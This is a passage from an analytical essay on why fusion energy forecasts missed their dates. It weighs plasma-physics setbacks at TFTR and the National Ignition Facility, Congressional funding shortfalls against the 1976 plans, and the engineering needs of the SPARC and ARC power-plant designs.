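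A tokamak can also lose its whole plasma at once, which physicists call a disruption. In May 1994, TFTR's operators invited Department of Energy officials to watch them try for 10 megawatts. One beam source had failed, so they relied on better confinement to make up the difference, knowing this raised the risk of a disruption. The plasma held its heat even better than they expected and reached 9.3 megawatts. Then it disrupted with more than 6 megajoules of energy in it, about as much as 1.5 kilograms of TNT releases. The machine took several days to recover. The team reached 10 megawatts that November, with more beam power and a magnetic field above the design value.

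Tokamaks have yet to enter one new regime, in which fusion reactions supply most of the plasma's heating. Alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so at a gain of Q they supply a fraction Q/(Q + 5) of the heating. That fraction was 11 percent at JET's best gain and would be 17 percent at breakeven. At ITER's intended gain of 10 it would be 67 percent, and the plasma would largely set its own temperature.

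Theorists predicted in the mid-1980s that fast alpha particles could set off waves in the magnetic field that would throw the particles out before they heated the fuel. TFTR's physicists first saw such waves in 1996. The waves start only above a certain alpha-particle pressure gradient, but Meade points out that most other effects of self-heating grow smoothly with gain. So ITER's forecast rests on another extrapolation, though its designers have some evidence about what to look for. The same is true of SPARC if it gets well beyond breakeven.

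### How the ignition codes failed

The laser case is the clearest example of a failed extrapolation because the laser itself worked as its builders promised. According to Science News' *Ignition Failed*, many simulations showed the National Ignition Facility igniting its capsules comfortably and releasing up to 100 times the energy the laser delivered. Many simulations had already predicted success for Nova, an earlier laser at the same laboratory, Livermore, but it never came close. Kirk Levedahl, who managed the ignition effort at the Department of Energy, later said that everyone knew they were making "an extrapolation beyond what we believed we could extrapolate to".

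By November 2011 the best shots had produced only 20 percent of the fusion energy that the codes predicted, even after modellers had adjusted the codes by hand, according to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* (2011). The following summer the department summarised the opinions of outside experts in Crandall's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012), which is unusually specific about what had gone wrong.

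Livermore scored its shots with an "experimental ignition threshold factor", on which a capsule that released one megajoule would score 1. A score of 0.3 to 0.5 would indicate substantial self-heating. The campaign had reached 0.1, the same as the previous November. The fuel's compression, measured by how much material an escaping alpha particle would have to cross, was within 15 percent of what was needed. But the pressure at the centre was only a third to a half of what was needed.

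The most serious problem was mixing. In an implosion, light hot plasma pushes on a heavier shell, and any bumps on the shell grow, much as ripples grow when a heavy liquid sits on top of a lighter one. If the bumps grow enough, pieces of the capsule end up in the fuel. Carbon and other heavier atoms radiate X-rays far more strongly than hydrogen does, so even a little capsule material cools the hot spot. The design called for an implosion speed of 370 kilometres per second, but above about 300, capsule material entered the fuel and the fusion yield dropped, which the review called a "mix cliff". At 300 kilometres per second, each gram of the shell carries only two-thirds as much kinetic energy as at 370.

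The designers had expected to blast away all but 0.28 milligrams of the capsule before mixing mattered, but it began to matter with 0.40 milligrams left. The codes also misjudged the X-rays that drive the implosion. To match the capsule's measured motion, modellers had to apply a correction of up to 60 percent. Just before the review, a better description of the capsule material cut that correction to about 20 percent.

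The reviewers worried most about the codes, because scientists who could not trust them had little basis for choosing the next experiment. Some asked whether the laser had enough energy to implode a capsule large enough to avoid the mixing. Several others were optimistic that ignition would come within a few years. John Nuckolls, who had once estimated that 1,000 joules would be enough, was on the panel but filed no written report.

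Four years later the government was even more doubtful. Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) describes an official review that found that the codes were "not capturing the necessary physics" and that no known design would guarantee ignition. Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, had predicted in 1995 that the intense beams would create instabilities in the plasma and spoil the symmetry of the implosion. He told the magazine that the review had vindicated him.

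### What had changed by 2022

As Bodner had warned, instabilities between the laser beams and the plasma made the implosions in the original experiments lopsided. He was wrong, however, that these problems could not be overcome. Over the next decade the Livermore team changed nearly everything about the target except its basic design. *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and Adams, 2022) describes the changes.

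Researchers first changed the timing of the laser pulse. A stronger opening burst heats the fuel slightly, which makes it harder to compress but smooths the implosion. The change increased the fusion yield about tenfold. In 2014 Hurricane, Callahan and colleagues reported that the fuel had released more fusion energy than it had absorbed, though the energy released was still a tiny fraction of the laser's energy.

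Then the team replaced the plastic capsules with diamond ones. Diamond is about three times as dense, so the shell can be thinner and the laser pulse shorter. A shorter pulse gives the metal can's inner wall less time to boil off into the path of the beams. The shorter pulse and a wider can allowed the team to remove most of the helium that had held the wall material back, which also removed much of the instability that Bodner had warned about.

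Next they made the capsules larger to absorb more energy. At first the larger diamond shells had voids inside and pits on their surfaces, but by August 2021 the manufacturers had cut the number of defects by orders of magnitude. The team had also narrowed the glass tube that fills the capsule from 5 thousandths of a millimetre to 2, because the tube was sending a jet of capsule material into the hot spot. Smaller openings for the laser beams kept more X-rays inside the can, and the team used the energy this saved to keep the laser at its peak for longer.

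The table follows the results, using figures from the 2022 paper and from Abu-Shawareb et al. on the breakeven shot.

| Shot | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 campaign | up to about 1.9 | a few thousandths | Plastic capsule, very high compression |
| February 2021 | 1.93 | 0.17 | Larger diamond capsule |
| August 2021 | 1.92 | 1.37 | Fewer defects, narrower fill tube, smaller openings, longer peak |
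| September 2022 | 2.05 | 1.2 | 8 percent more laser energy, thicker capsule, but a flattened implosion |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.1 | Better symmetry |

### A missing ingredient or too little energy

Later shots suggest that the laser's users were missing something in 2012, and that a lack of energy was not their main problem. The two shots of 2021 come closest to a controlled comparison. The August shot used practically the same laser energy as the earlier one and slightly lower peak power, yet the yield rose eightfold, more than twice what the team had expected. Adding 8 percent more energy in September 2022 did not raise the yield by itself, and the later jumps, to breakeven that December and to the record of April 2025, took almost no additional energy.

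But energy did matter. When the team tried to repeat the August 2021 result, small flaws in the capsules and slight imbalances between the beams reduced the yield by factors of two to five. The design was so close to the ignition threshold that ordinary variation could push it back under. Using 8 percent more laser energy allowed a thicker capsule, which tolerates flaws better, so it improved reliability as well as yield. In *How ignition and target gain > 1 was achieved in inertial fusion* (2023), the Livermore physicist Hurricane describes the extra energy as "very beneficial".

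He also explains why the question has no clear answer. Capsule material in the hot spot increases the energy needed for ignition, as does any asymmetry, so a rougher capsule needs a bigger laser. The facility's laser was too small for the capsules of 2012 but big enough for those of 2022, although its energy had risen by only about a tenth. A much larger laser might have ignited the 2012 capsules, but nobody has built one.

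I still think the missing ingredient is the main explanation, though it was really a long list of small ones. Hurricane writes that there was no mysterious physical obstacle, and that the conditions at which the fuel ignited were consistent with the theoretical prediction. The planners had underestimated how precisely they would have to control the laser and make the targets. The 2009 forecast was right that a working design existed for a laser of about that size, but finding it took more than a decade instead of the predicted three years.

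The best evidence for the physics explanation may be how much forecasts improved once researchers had data from the right conditions. Before the December 2022 shot, Livermore ran a model that combined simulations with machine learning on the results of earlier shots. Its average prediction was about 2.5 megajoules, and the shot produced 3.1. Researchers had no comparable shots with which to calibrate the earlier codes, whose predictions were at one point off by a factor of five even after adjustment.

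That improvement covers only the kind of implosion the team has already made. The designs of 2010 to 2012 aimed for much higher compression and gain, and no design of that type had worked as expected by 2023. Every breakthrough had come from gentler, low-gain designs. Capsule materials still seemed stiffer under pressure than the models predicted, and no one had fully explained why. The breakeven shot burned about 4 percent of its fuel, and burning a larger share will take more compression.

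## The funding explanation: the forecasts assumed money that was not paid

Plasma physics is a poor explanation for the longest gaps in fusion's record. Physicists had found ways around the confinement crisis by 1986, yet forty years later nobody has finished the larger machine that was supposed to follow TFTR. Many people who worked on American fusion give a simpler reason, which is that the forecasts included a cost as well as a date for a reactor, and Congress did not provide the money.

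Stephen Dean has long argued that fusion missed its forecasts because they assumed money that was not paid. His *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) compares the budgets in the 1976 plan, which his committee wrote, with what the programme received, and describes a "downhill slide" since 1980. The best-known version of the argument comes from a group of MIT researchers, who wrote in Slashdot's *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions* (2012) that a working plant was "about $80-billion away", counting money from all countries, rather than a certain number of years away. They had a stake in the argument because the government was proposing to close their tokamak.

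### The five funding paths of 1976

Planners at the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) did not control their budget, so they wrote five plans, called "Logics", each for a different level of spending. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and run from 1978 until the demonstration reactor starts up.

| Path | Pace | Reactor starts | Total cost (billions) | Highest yearly budget (millions) |
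|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at whatever level Congress chose | Perhaps never | No total | No peak |
| II | Moderate growth | 2005 | 16.2 | 855 |
| III | Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 | 15.5 | 1,041 |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 | 1,329 |
| V | All-out | 1990 | 20.1 | About 2,100 |

The plan is usually quoted at roughly $15 billion, but a smaller yearly budget would have delayed the reactor without making it cheaper. Path II was projected to cost more than path IV, although its reactor would come twelve years later. The main machines cost about the same on either path, but the slower path had to pay for laboratories and staff for twelve more years. On path I, the yearly budget might never be enough to build the next large machine, so the planners warned that a practical system might never come.

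The forecasts depended on technical results as well as money. The planners intended to review tokamaks in 1979 and rate the physics and the engineering as good, fair or poor. On the aggressive budget, optimistic results would have brought the reactor forward to 1995 and pessimistic ones pushed it back to 2005. If the ratings were poor, the planners would reassess in 1982, and they gave no reactor date for that case. People who quote the 1998 date as a promise that Congress broke usually leave out these conditions.

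### What Congress paid

*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, lists every appropriation for magnetic fusion since 1951. The figures below compare those appropriations with the plan in millions of 1978 dollars, converted using the inflation rates implied by Rowberg's table.

| Fiscal year | Path III (reactor in 1998) | Path II (reactor in 2005) | Appropriated |
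|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 303 | 325 |
| 1982 | 755 | 403 | 322 |
| 1986 | 794 | 506 | 231 |
| 1990 | 746 | 613 | 173 |
| 1995 | 1,041 | 600 | 168 |
| 1996 | 852 | 571 | 108 |

In 1978 Congress gave the programme more than path II required. The plan then called for steep increases to build the next machines, but the real budget stayed level until the early 1980s and shrank after that. Between 1978 and 1998 the programme received about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, which was 29 percent of what the reference path needed over those years and 41 percent of what path II needed.

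Dean and leaders of the main American fusion laboratories also focused mainly on the shortfall in *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990), and asked for about $600 million a year from the mid-1990s. In its plan that same year, the Stever panel assumed that the budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Dean recounts that Congress instead cut it from $365 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997.

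The cuts ended individual machines. Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* describes one at Livermore, a large magnetic machine that took nearly a decade to develop. Three hundred people gathered to dedicate it on February 21, 1986. The Department of Energy shut it down the same day to save money, and nobody ever switched it on.

The Compact Ignition Tokamak mattered more to the forecasts. Its designers wanted more than 100 megawatts of fusion power for about five seconds, from a plasma that largely heated itself, and expected construction to cost about $800 million in 1990 dollars. Congress refused the construction money in 1988, citing the budget, and the department cancelled the project in the early 1990s. Dean is too confident in thinking that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the country had built it, because no tokamak has yet come close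 to ignition and the design again relied on extrapolation. But even from a disappointing machine, researchers would have learned in the 1990s how a self-heated plasma behaves, which they still do not know.

TFTR's early closure did less damage. In July 1995 a panel of President Clinton's science advisers recommended running it for three more years, at about $50 million a year, but Congress had it shut down in 1997. TFTR probably would not have reached breakeven if it had kept running, though its physicists had only just begun to see the waves that fast alpha particles set off.

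The same panel's report, PCAST's *The U.S. Program of Fusion Energy Research and Development* (1995), puts the combined fusion spending of Europe and Japan at more than three times that of the United States, which complicates the funding explanation. Adding their spending to the American budget gives at least $670 million in 1978 dollars for 1995, more than path II required that year. The comparison is rough, since the three programmes overlapped and the 1976 planners had costed a purely American effort. Still, fusion was not severely underfunded worldwide in the 1990s, and the better-funded programmes did not build a demonstration reactor either.

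### How to score a forecast whose condition failed

"If Congress spends this much, a reactor will run in 1998" is a conditional forecast. Congress did not spend that much, so the forecast was never tested, and critics who count 1998 as a miss are wrong. With a third of the money, the planners said only that a reactor might never come.

Supporters often make the opposite mistake. They show that the money never came and conclude that the date would have held if it had. But the missing money doesn't show whether the forecast was right. Rowberg is careful on this point, writing that with the funding, scientists "might" have proved fusion feasible and a demonstration plant could "possibly" have run on the 1970s timetable.

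Forecasting whether a reactor will exist in 1998 also requires forecasting whether the plan will be funded. Suppose Congress has a one-in-five chance of paying for the plan, and the reactor has an even chance of being ready on time if it does and no chance otherwise. The chance of a reactor in 1998 is then 10 percent. By 1995 there was plenty of evidence about the chance of funding. The 1976 plan, the 1980 act and the 1990 panel had all assumed large increases, and none had arrived.

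The presidential panel handled this better than its predecessors. It estimated that building a demonstration reactor by 2025 would cost an average of $645 million a year until 2005, but said such budgets seemed unrealistic. It also described what $320 million a year would buy, and saw no realistic hope of meeting the 2025 date at that level. Congress appropriated $244 million for the following year. The panel was right that the lower budget would not produce a reactor by 2025, although it is easy to be right when forecasting that something will not happen.

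Congress left most of the 1976 plan unfunded, but some parts of it can still be tested. One is TFTR, which Congress paid for. It started only about a year after ERDA's date of mid-1981, but it did not reach breakeven.

ERDA's prices may also have been too low. It allowed $800 million for an experimental reactor that would make net electricity and $1.2 billion for the demonstration plant, or about $1.5 billion and $2.3 billion in 1990 dollars. By 1990 Baldwin and his co-authors, including Dean, expected the demonstration plant to cost $4 billion. They also cited an estimate of $4.9 billion for ITER, which was meant to test a reactor's technology rather than to supply electricity. If those later estimates were nearer the truth, the programme would have run short even if Congress had paid the 1976 budget in full.

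The timetable had a similar weakness. On the reference path, work on TFTR's successor would have begun in 1979, before TFTR had run. Its designers would have had to use the misleading confinement data of the 1970s. Funding the plan on time would therefore have paid for a design based on the wrong formula, though the high-confinement mode might have rescued the design.

### Projects that got their money and still ran late

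The National Ignition Facility is a useful test because it was funded from the weapons budget, where money was easier to find. In 1995 the Department of Energy approved the laser at a cost of about $2.1 billion, including supporting research, with completion due in 2002. Livermore expected ignition by 2003. In GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000), congressional auditors estimated the cost at $3.9 billion, and by then completion was expected in 2008 and ignition in 2010. The laser was finished in 2009 and achieved ignition in 2022, nineteen years later than first forecast.

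The auditors mostly blamed management. The person in charge of the project had little experience running large projects and did not control the separate research the laser depended on. Livermore's laser director kept assuring Congress and the department that all was well while his staff briefed him on growing evidence of problems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Dept. Admits Laser Program Has Major Flaws* (1999), the department admitted the overruns less than three months after the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, declared the project "on time and on budget".

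The project then ran into problems with the physics. By September 2012, when the ignition campaign ended in failure, it had cost more than $5 billion and was costing about $290 million a year to run (Broad, 2012, *So Far Unfruitful, Fusion Project Faces a Frugal Congress*). Lack of money therefore does not explain the missed 2012 deadline.

Funding explains only part of ITER's delay. Dean attributes its failure to start construction in the 1990s mostly to finance, and the record supports him. The United States left in 1998 over a price of about €10 billion, and the remaining partners halved the cost by redesigning the machine. After the founding agreement of 2006, though, the partners kept paying as the estimate rose to around €15 billion in 2010, and the machine still fell behind schedule. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* attributes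 the recent delays to the pandemic, cracks in the pipes that cool the thermal shields, and a halt to assembly in 2022 while the French nuclear regulator examined the radiation shielding.

Some of the delay arose only because the schedule had been impossible to meet. The 2016 timetable left no time for unexpected problems. That same year, according to an earlier Physics World article, the US Department of Energy called its dates "not realistically achievable" and suggested 2028 for the first plasma instead of 2025. ITER's current head, Pietro Barabaschi, agreed after taking over. He said in *International fusion energy project faces delays, says chief* (2023) that the 2025 date "wasn't realistic in the first place", even before his staff found that parts of the vessel did not fit together properly. In a 2025 talk, *Progress of ITER, and some perspectives on fusion*, he listed "historically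 inadequate project execution performance" among the problems he had been dealing with.

These two projects suggest how far the 1976 dates might have slipped even with full funding. The laser took fourteen years from approval to completion instead of seven. If the whole reference plan had also taken twice as long, a fully funded demonstration reactor would have arrived in about 2020. TFTR slipped much less, so the factor of two is only a guess.

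### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the funding view have good answers to some of this. The 1976 plan allowed for three test reactors and two experimental power reactors, with different designs and overlapping schedules, so a failure in one would not have stopped the rest. After the money for that had gone, what remained was ITER, one enormous machine built by many governments, with nearly everyone else waiting for its results. The MIT researchers likewise said that other experiments could run in parallel with ITER and bring a demonstration reactor closer.

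They can also cite the laser as evidence. The auditors found that its first budget was so small that an overrun was virtually guaranteed. It eventually worked because Congress kept funding it for ten years after the 2012 campaign failed. Broad reported that analysts expected the laser to survive because it was also useful for maintaining nuclear weapons, a purpose both parties supported. TFTR had no such second purpose, and Congress closed it. The comparison suggests that a programme is much more likely to succeed if it can survive missed deadlines.

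This is a strong argument that money was necessary, since a machine that Congress cancelled could not produce results. But it doesn't show that the forecast dates were right. In 2012 the MIT group thought a crash programme could produce a demonstration reactor in about twenty years. The 1976 reference path had allowed 22 years, so 36 years of research had barely shortened the expected wait. The estimated cost had not fallen either. The 1976 plan comes to roughly $50 billion in 2012 dollars, against the group's $80 billion, though the two are not strictly comparable because the group's figure covers the whole world and a working plant.

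### Early dates win money, and missed dates lose it

Budgets and forecasts also affected each other. Rowberg's history of Congress's reports shows how early dates helped win funding in the 1970s. In 1971 officials told Congress that they could prove fusion feasible by 1980 with enough money, and Congress gave them more than they had asked for. In 1974 they moved the demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, and the committee in charge raised the budget and told them to hurry. In 1976 they moved it to 2005 to 2010. The committee called the slippage "unacceptable", added money and directed them to aim for the late 1990s.

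That last exchange changes how the 1998 date looks, because the planners had worked out a slower timetable and their funders had made clear which date they wanted. This does not imply that anyone was dishonest, since the reference path was a real calculation with its assumptions written down. But when a committee rejects the slower timetables an agency offers, the agency will soon end up defending a fast one.

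The delays then led to less funding. In 1984, when officials were saying practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years off, the House Appropriations Committee voted for $64 million less than the administration had requested. In 1989 Congress remarked that the date for commercial fusion kept moving further away. Rowberg treats this realisation as a turning point, after which Congress stopped setting target dates and its financial support declined. Dean says Congress made the 1996 cuts because it was impatient after the ITER partners could not agree to start building. Those cuts closed TFTR and ended plans for its replacement, which guaranteed more missed milestones.

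Missed dates only partly explain the cuts, because a later forecast date brought more money in 1974 and 1976 but less in 1984. By 1984 oil prices were falling from their late-1970s peak, and the sense of urgency had faded. Rowberg finds that Congress's support for fusion followed its worries about energy throughout the programme's history, and those worries had little to do with what fusion researchers did.

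People who plan large projects are similarly tempted to understate cost and time. A government is more likely to approve a laser at $2.1 billion than at $3.9 billion, and a council of governments may accept a date of 2025 more easily than one of 2034. The National Ignition Facility started with a budget that its own auditors thought could not work, and ITER adopted its 2016 schedule after one of its main partners had said it could not be met. Both projects went ahead, and by the time the real figures emerged, the governments had already spent too much to withdraw easily.

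## The threshold explanation: set too low, or missing most of what a power plant needs

Money and plasma physics explain why fusion machines came late or fell short, but not whether forecasters were tracking the right number. Some physicists think they were, and that fusion performance depends on the strength and size of the magnetic field, of which the tokamaks of the 1990s had only about half of what they needed. The opposing view is that no measurement of the plasma could have predicted when a power station would be ready, because most of what a station needs lies outside the plasma.

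### Field times radius

Ian Hutchinson, who led MIT's tokamak experiment for many years, gave the simplest version of the rule in a letter to Inference (2022). For a plasma to come close to heating itself, the magnetic field in tesla times the radius of the plasma ring in metres has to exceed about 20. By his figures, the product was around 10 for JET, TFTR and JT-60, and nobody has since run a tokamak with a higher one.

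A magnetic field holds plasma by pressing on it, and that pressure rises with the square of the field's strength. A plasma becomes unstable once its own pressure exceeds a small fraction of the field's, so doubling the field lets it hold four times the plasma pressure. At the temperatures tokamaks aim for, fusion power per cubic metre rises roughly with the square of the plasma pressure, so doubling the field allows about sixteen times the power from the same volume.

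A stronger field also improves the insulation because it lets the plasma carry more current without disrupting, and the triple product rises with the square of the current. For a given shape, the maximum current is proportional to field times radius, which is why Hutchinson's product works as a guide. A machine with twice the field can therefore have half the radius, and so an eighth of the volume, for about the same gain.

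When ITER's engineers chose its magnets, the best practical superconductor, a niobium-tin compound, could work in a field of about 13 tesla at the coil, which gives five or six tesla in the middle of the plasma. At that field, a gain of 10 requires a radius of about six metres. *Overview of the SPARC tokamak* (Creely, Greenwald and colleagues, 2020) points out that ITER was therefore the smallest machine that could reach that gain with the magnets of its day. Its size made it slow and expensive to build. Copper coils can reach higher fields, and the Compact Ignition Tokamak would have used them, but they consume too much electricity for a power plant.

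The newer superconductor in SPARC's magnets, rare-earth barium copper oxide, removed the limit. Physicists had seen its promise for fusion years earlier, but it is brittle and manufacturers could not make it in quantity. By about 2018 they could produce it as a thin layer on a metal tape that engineers can wind into coils. Heninger (2025) writes in *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* that the tape made it possible for venture capital to fund a first reactor. Commonwealth Fusion Systems supplies the tape to other fusion companies, so several competing designs now depend on it.

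| Machine | Field (tesla) | Radius (metres) | Field × radius | Current (million amperes) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JET, 1997 | 3.6 | about 3 | 11 | 4.1 | 0.64, achieved |
| SPARC | 12.2 | 1.85 | 23 | 8.7 | 11, projected |
| ITER | 5.3 | 6.2 | 33 | 15 | 10, goal |
| ARC | 11.4 | 4.62 | 53 | 12 | about 50, projected |

### Why SPARC's backers expect breakeven

SPARC will have about 2 percent of ITER's volume, yet its designers project a similar gain. The projected gain is 11 if the plasma holds heat as well as the standard formula for the high-confinement mode predicts, and 2 if it holds heat only 70 percent as well.

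Muraca, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Modeling of SPARC H-mode Scenarios*, found that simulated plasmas could pass breakeven at 8 tesla, two-thirds of the full field, provided little tungsten got into them. *Core performance predictions in projected SPARC first-campaign plasmas with nonlinear CGYRO* (2024) reports that the team has studied the low-confinement mode for the real attempt. Breakeven in that mode would take less fusion power and produce fewer neutrons, so people could still enter the vessel afterwards to repair and upgrade it.

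The margin is thinner than it looks, because gain becomes very sensitive to insulation as the fuel's own heat takes over from outside heating. In *Impact of model uncertainty on SPARC operating scenario predictions with empirical modeling*, Saltzman, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) calculate that a 15 percent error in confinement time, about the usual scatter around the formula, could put SPARC's gain anywhere from 4 to ignition. They then simulated the machine's main operating plan thousands of times, drawing each uncertain quantity at random and independently, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In 58 percent of cases, some density and temperature within SPARC's limits gave a gain above 2, so the odds of passing 1 must be better. The team works at MIT and Commonwealth, so the estimate does not come from critics of the machine.

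Daniel Jassby, a retired Princeton fusion physicist, answered Hutchinson with a more pessimistic extrapolation. He started from Alcator C-Mod, MIT's small high-field tokamak, which heated its plasma in nearly the same way SPARC will. If gain grows with the square of the radius and the fourth power of the field, C-Mod's best result implies a gain of only 0.6 in SPARC. If gain grows with the cube of the radius instead, the predicted gain is about 2. Physicists know the exponent for the radius only from smaller machines.

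*Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation* (Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues, 2026) challenges the choice of variable. It tests which kind of formula, fitted only to older tokamaks, would best have predicted the next one. Formulas with three or four variables did best. Plasma current, size and heating power mattered most, and magnetic field had almost no effect of its own. This doesn't refute SPARC's designers, since a compact machine needs a strong field to carry a large current. The paper's fits put SPARC's confinement at 69 to 88 percent of the standard prediction, partly because metal walls seem to worsen confinement. Even the lowest figure is close to the 70 percent at which Creely and colleagues still expect a gain of 2.

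The implications for a power plant are worse. Butt and colleagues find that fusion power rises with roughly the square of the current, and infer that a gigawatt takes at least 20 million amperes. ARC, Commonwealth's planned plant, would have 12 million, at which their formula gives about 280 megawatts. The models behind ARC's design give 900 to 1,300 megawatts, with the more detailed ones tending towards the lower end, according to *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* (2026). The formula is crude because it rests on nine data points, two of them projections and none from a machine that is both large and high-field. It may well underrate ARC, but a gap of three or four times is too big to ignore.

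### The 2022 forecast

The new magnets made at least one physicist much more optimistic about fusion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), an anonymous contest entry on a popular blog, a professional plasma physicist gave an 80 percent chance that "we will get fusion" by 2035 and 90 percent by 2040. His figures had been 50 and 70 percent when ITER was the only serious contender. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review Contest 2022 Winners* (2022) credited the review to "TheChaostician", who is Jeffrey Heninger. He calls it "my book review" in the discussion below his 2025 essay.

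He defined "getting fusion" as reaching a gain above 5, in either a steady plasma or a pulsed machine that fires at least once a second, or selling fusion power to the grid. He chose 5 because a fully optimised plant could then cover its own electricity use, though Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a magnetic plant would need a gain nearer 20 to be worth building. He listed SPARC among the candidates even though its pulses will last only ten seconds, so the forecast could come true without anyone building a fusion power station. The post *Forecasting fusion power* misread the review as an argument that commercial fusion was 10 to 15 years away, and a commenter replied that it predicted only research reactors.

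He also gave SPARC a 70 percent chance of meeting his definition by 2030. That looks high compared with the later simulations, in which only 58 percent of cases passed a gain of 2.

### What a power plant needs besides gain

Commonwealth Fusion Systems made a threshold forecast in *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS' ARC fusion power plant*: "Once SPARC works, we know ARC plants will, too." The company concedes in the same article that the physics papers it announces mostly leave out engineering. Hutchinson, who is hopeful about SPARC, and Jassby, who is not, agree that engineering may decide whether fusion is practical.

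The table shows how much ARC would have to do that SPARC will not. The figures for heat leaving the plasma are the sum of the outside heating and the alpha particles' share of the fusion power.

| | SPARC | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 140 megawatts | about 1,100 megawatts |
| Heat leaving the plasma | about 40 megawatts | about 240 megawatts |
| Length of a pulse | 10 seconds | 15 minutes |
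| Deuterium-tritium pulses | about 200 in all, by Jassby's estimate | about 90 a day |
| Source of tritium | outside suppliers | its own blanket |
| Electricity for the grid | none | 400 megawatts |

Tritium is the least familiar of these problems. Half of any stock decays in about twelve years, so nature holds very little, and a plant has to make its own. Engineers plan to surround the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, which turns neutrons into tritium and helium. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so there is little room for waste. But a tokamak burns only a small part of its fuel on each pass and has to recover the rest from the exhaust and the walls. Suppose a fraction *f* of the injected tritium burns, and the plant loses a fraction *L* of what remains. For every nucleus burned, the blanket must then breed

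1 + L × (1 − f) / f

nuclei. In Jassby's example both fractions are 1 percent, which means breeding two nuclei for each one burned, and he rightly calls that impossible. If 5 percent of the fuel burns, the minimum he cites from leading blanket designers, the requirement drops to about 1.2. In JET and TFTR the burned fraction averaged 0.01 percent.

Jassby concludes that tokamaks will never breed enough tritium, but his loss rate is an assumption, and Hutchinson notes that many studies disagree with him. Measurement can't settle the question yet because no one has run a breeding blanket around a burning plasma. *Impact of energetic alpha particles on core turbulence* (2026) describes ARC's blanket as a bath of molten salt that would also carry away the heat. In July 2026 Commonwealth joined LIBRTI, a British programme for testing tritium breeding, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems'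 *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026).

The same neutrons damage the machine. They knock atoms out of place in the metal around the plasma, which makes it brittle, and they make it radioactive. No one has exposed a reactor wall to fusion neutrons for anything like a plant's working life, and SPARC won't either. Jassby bases his estimate of 200 shots on the ten grams of tritium that the company may keep on site. At ten seconds each, those shots would add up to 33 minutes of burning, or about two of ARC's pulses.

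Work on heat exhaust is further along. Heat that leaves the plasma follows the magnetic field to a narrow strip of wall in a region called the divertor. ARC's operators would add argon or neon there to radiate the heat over a wider area and form a cooler layer in front of the metal. Existing tokamaks can do this at lower power, and SPARC has the same kind of divertor. But a strong field makes the problem harder, because a compact machine has less wall to spread the heat over. Some of the gas also reaches the core and dilutes the fuel. When Saltzman and colleagues accounted for this effect of argon in SPARC, the machine's best density and temperature changed. Creely and colleagues had left exhaust and neutron loads out of their chart relating gain to field and size.

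Continuous operation is only partly feasible. A transformer effect would drive ARC's plasma current, but it runs down, so the plant would pause for a minute after each 15-minute pulse. The Chinese tokamak EAST was built for pulses of about 1,000 seconds, which is long enough, but it burns no tritium.

ARC's designers also expect about one disruption a day, or one in every 90 pulses. *ARC disruption physics and strategy* (2026) lists melting of the inner wall and violent forces on the metal parts among the dangers. The company plans to soften disruptions with injected gas and restart quickly, whereas TFTR took several days to recover from its disruption in 1994. The gap is even larger for a laser plant, which would need 10 to 20 shots a second at about 100 megajoules each. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility was limited to 20 to 30 ignition attempts a year.

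Estimates of maintenance and cost are almost entirely guesswork. ARC's vacuum vessel will be replaceable, so no single vessel has to last as long as the plant, but each replacement would mean handling radioactive parts while the plant earns nothing. Cost studies typically assume a magnetic fusion plant will run about 75 percent of the time, but no operating record supports the figure.

*Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) gathers the cost assumptions from 56 studies published since 1975. On average, the studies put construction of a first magnetic plant at $12,592 per kilowatt and the tenth at $6,086, in 2018 dollars, which implies that costs fall by 19.5 percent with each doubling of the number of plants built. Fission costs have historically fallen by 2 to 15 percent per doubling, and in some cases they rose. Ten plants amount to 3.3 doublings, so at the fission rates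 the tenth fusion plant would cost between about $7,300 and $11,800 per kilowatt. For laser fusion the implied fall is 30 percent per doubling, but the studies give no price for a first laser plant, so Böhnlein and colleagues estimated one by adding 30 percent to the magnetic figure. Their comparison with fission is fair, though they are sceptics who would rather governments concentrated on renewables. Dennis Whyte, one of SPARC's designers, also treats the economics as an open question. He co-wrote a study of what would make fusion profitable, which MIT News' *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026) announced in August.

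### The odds of meeting every requirement

Suppose a plant depends on five requirements, each with an 80 percent chance of being met on time. If they are independent, the chance that all five are met on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A forecaster who is confident about each requirement should still expect a delay. The chance that the plant eventually works may be much higher.

Real requirements are rarely independent. They often share a budget, managers and a pool of engineers, which raises the chance of meeting them all. Suppose a programme is equally likely to be well or badly run, and each requirement has a 95 percent chance of being met on time in a good programme and 65 percent in a bad one. Each still averages 80 percent, but the chance of meeting all five on time rises to about 44 percent. If the requirements were always met or missed together, it would be 80 percent.

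Conflicts between requirements lower the joint chance of meeting them all. A stronger magnetic field allows a smaller machine but concentrates its exhaust, and more argon protects the wall but dilutes the fuel. If solving one problem regularly makes another worse, the joint chance can fall below 33 percent.

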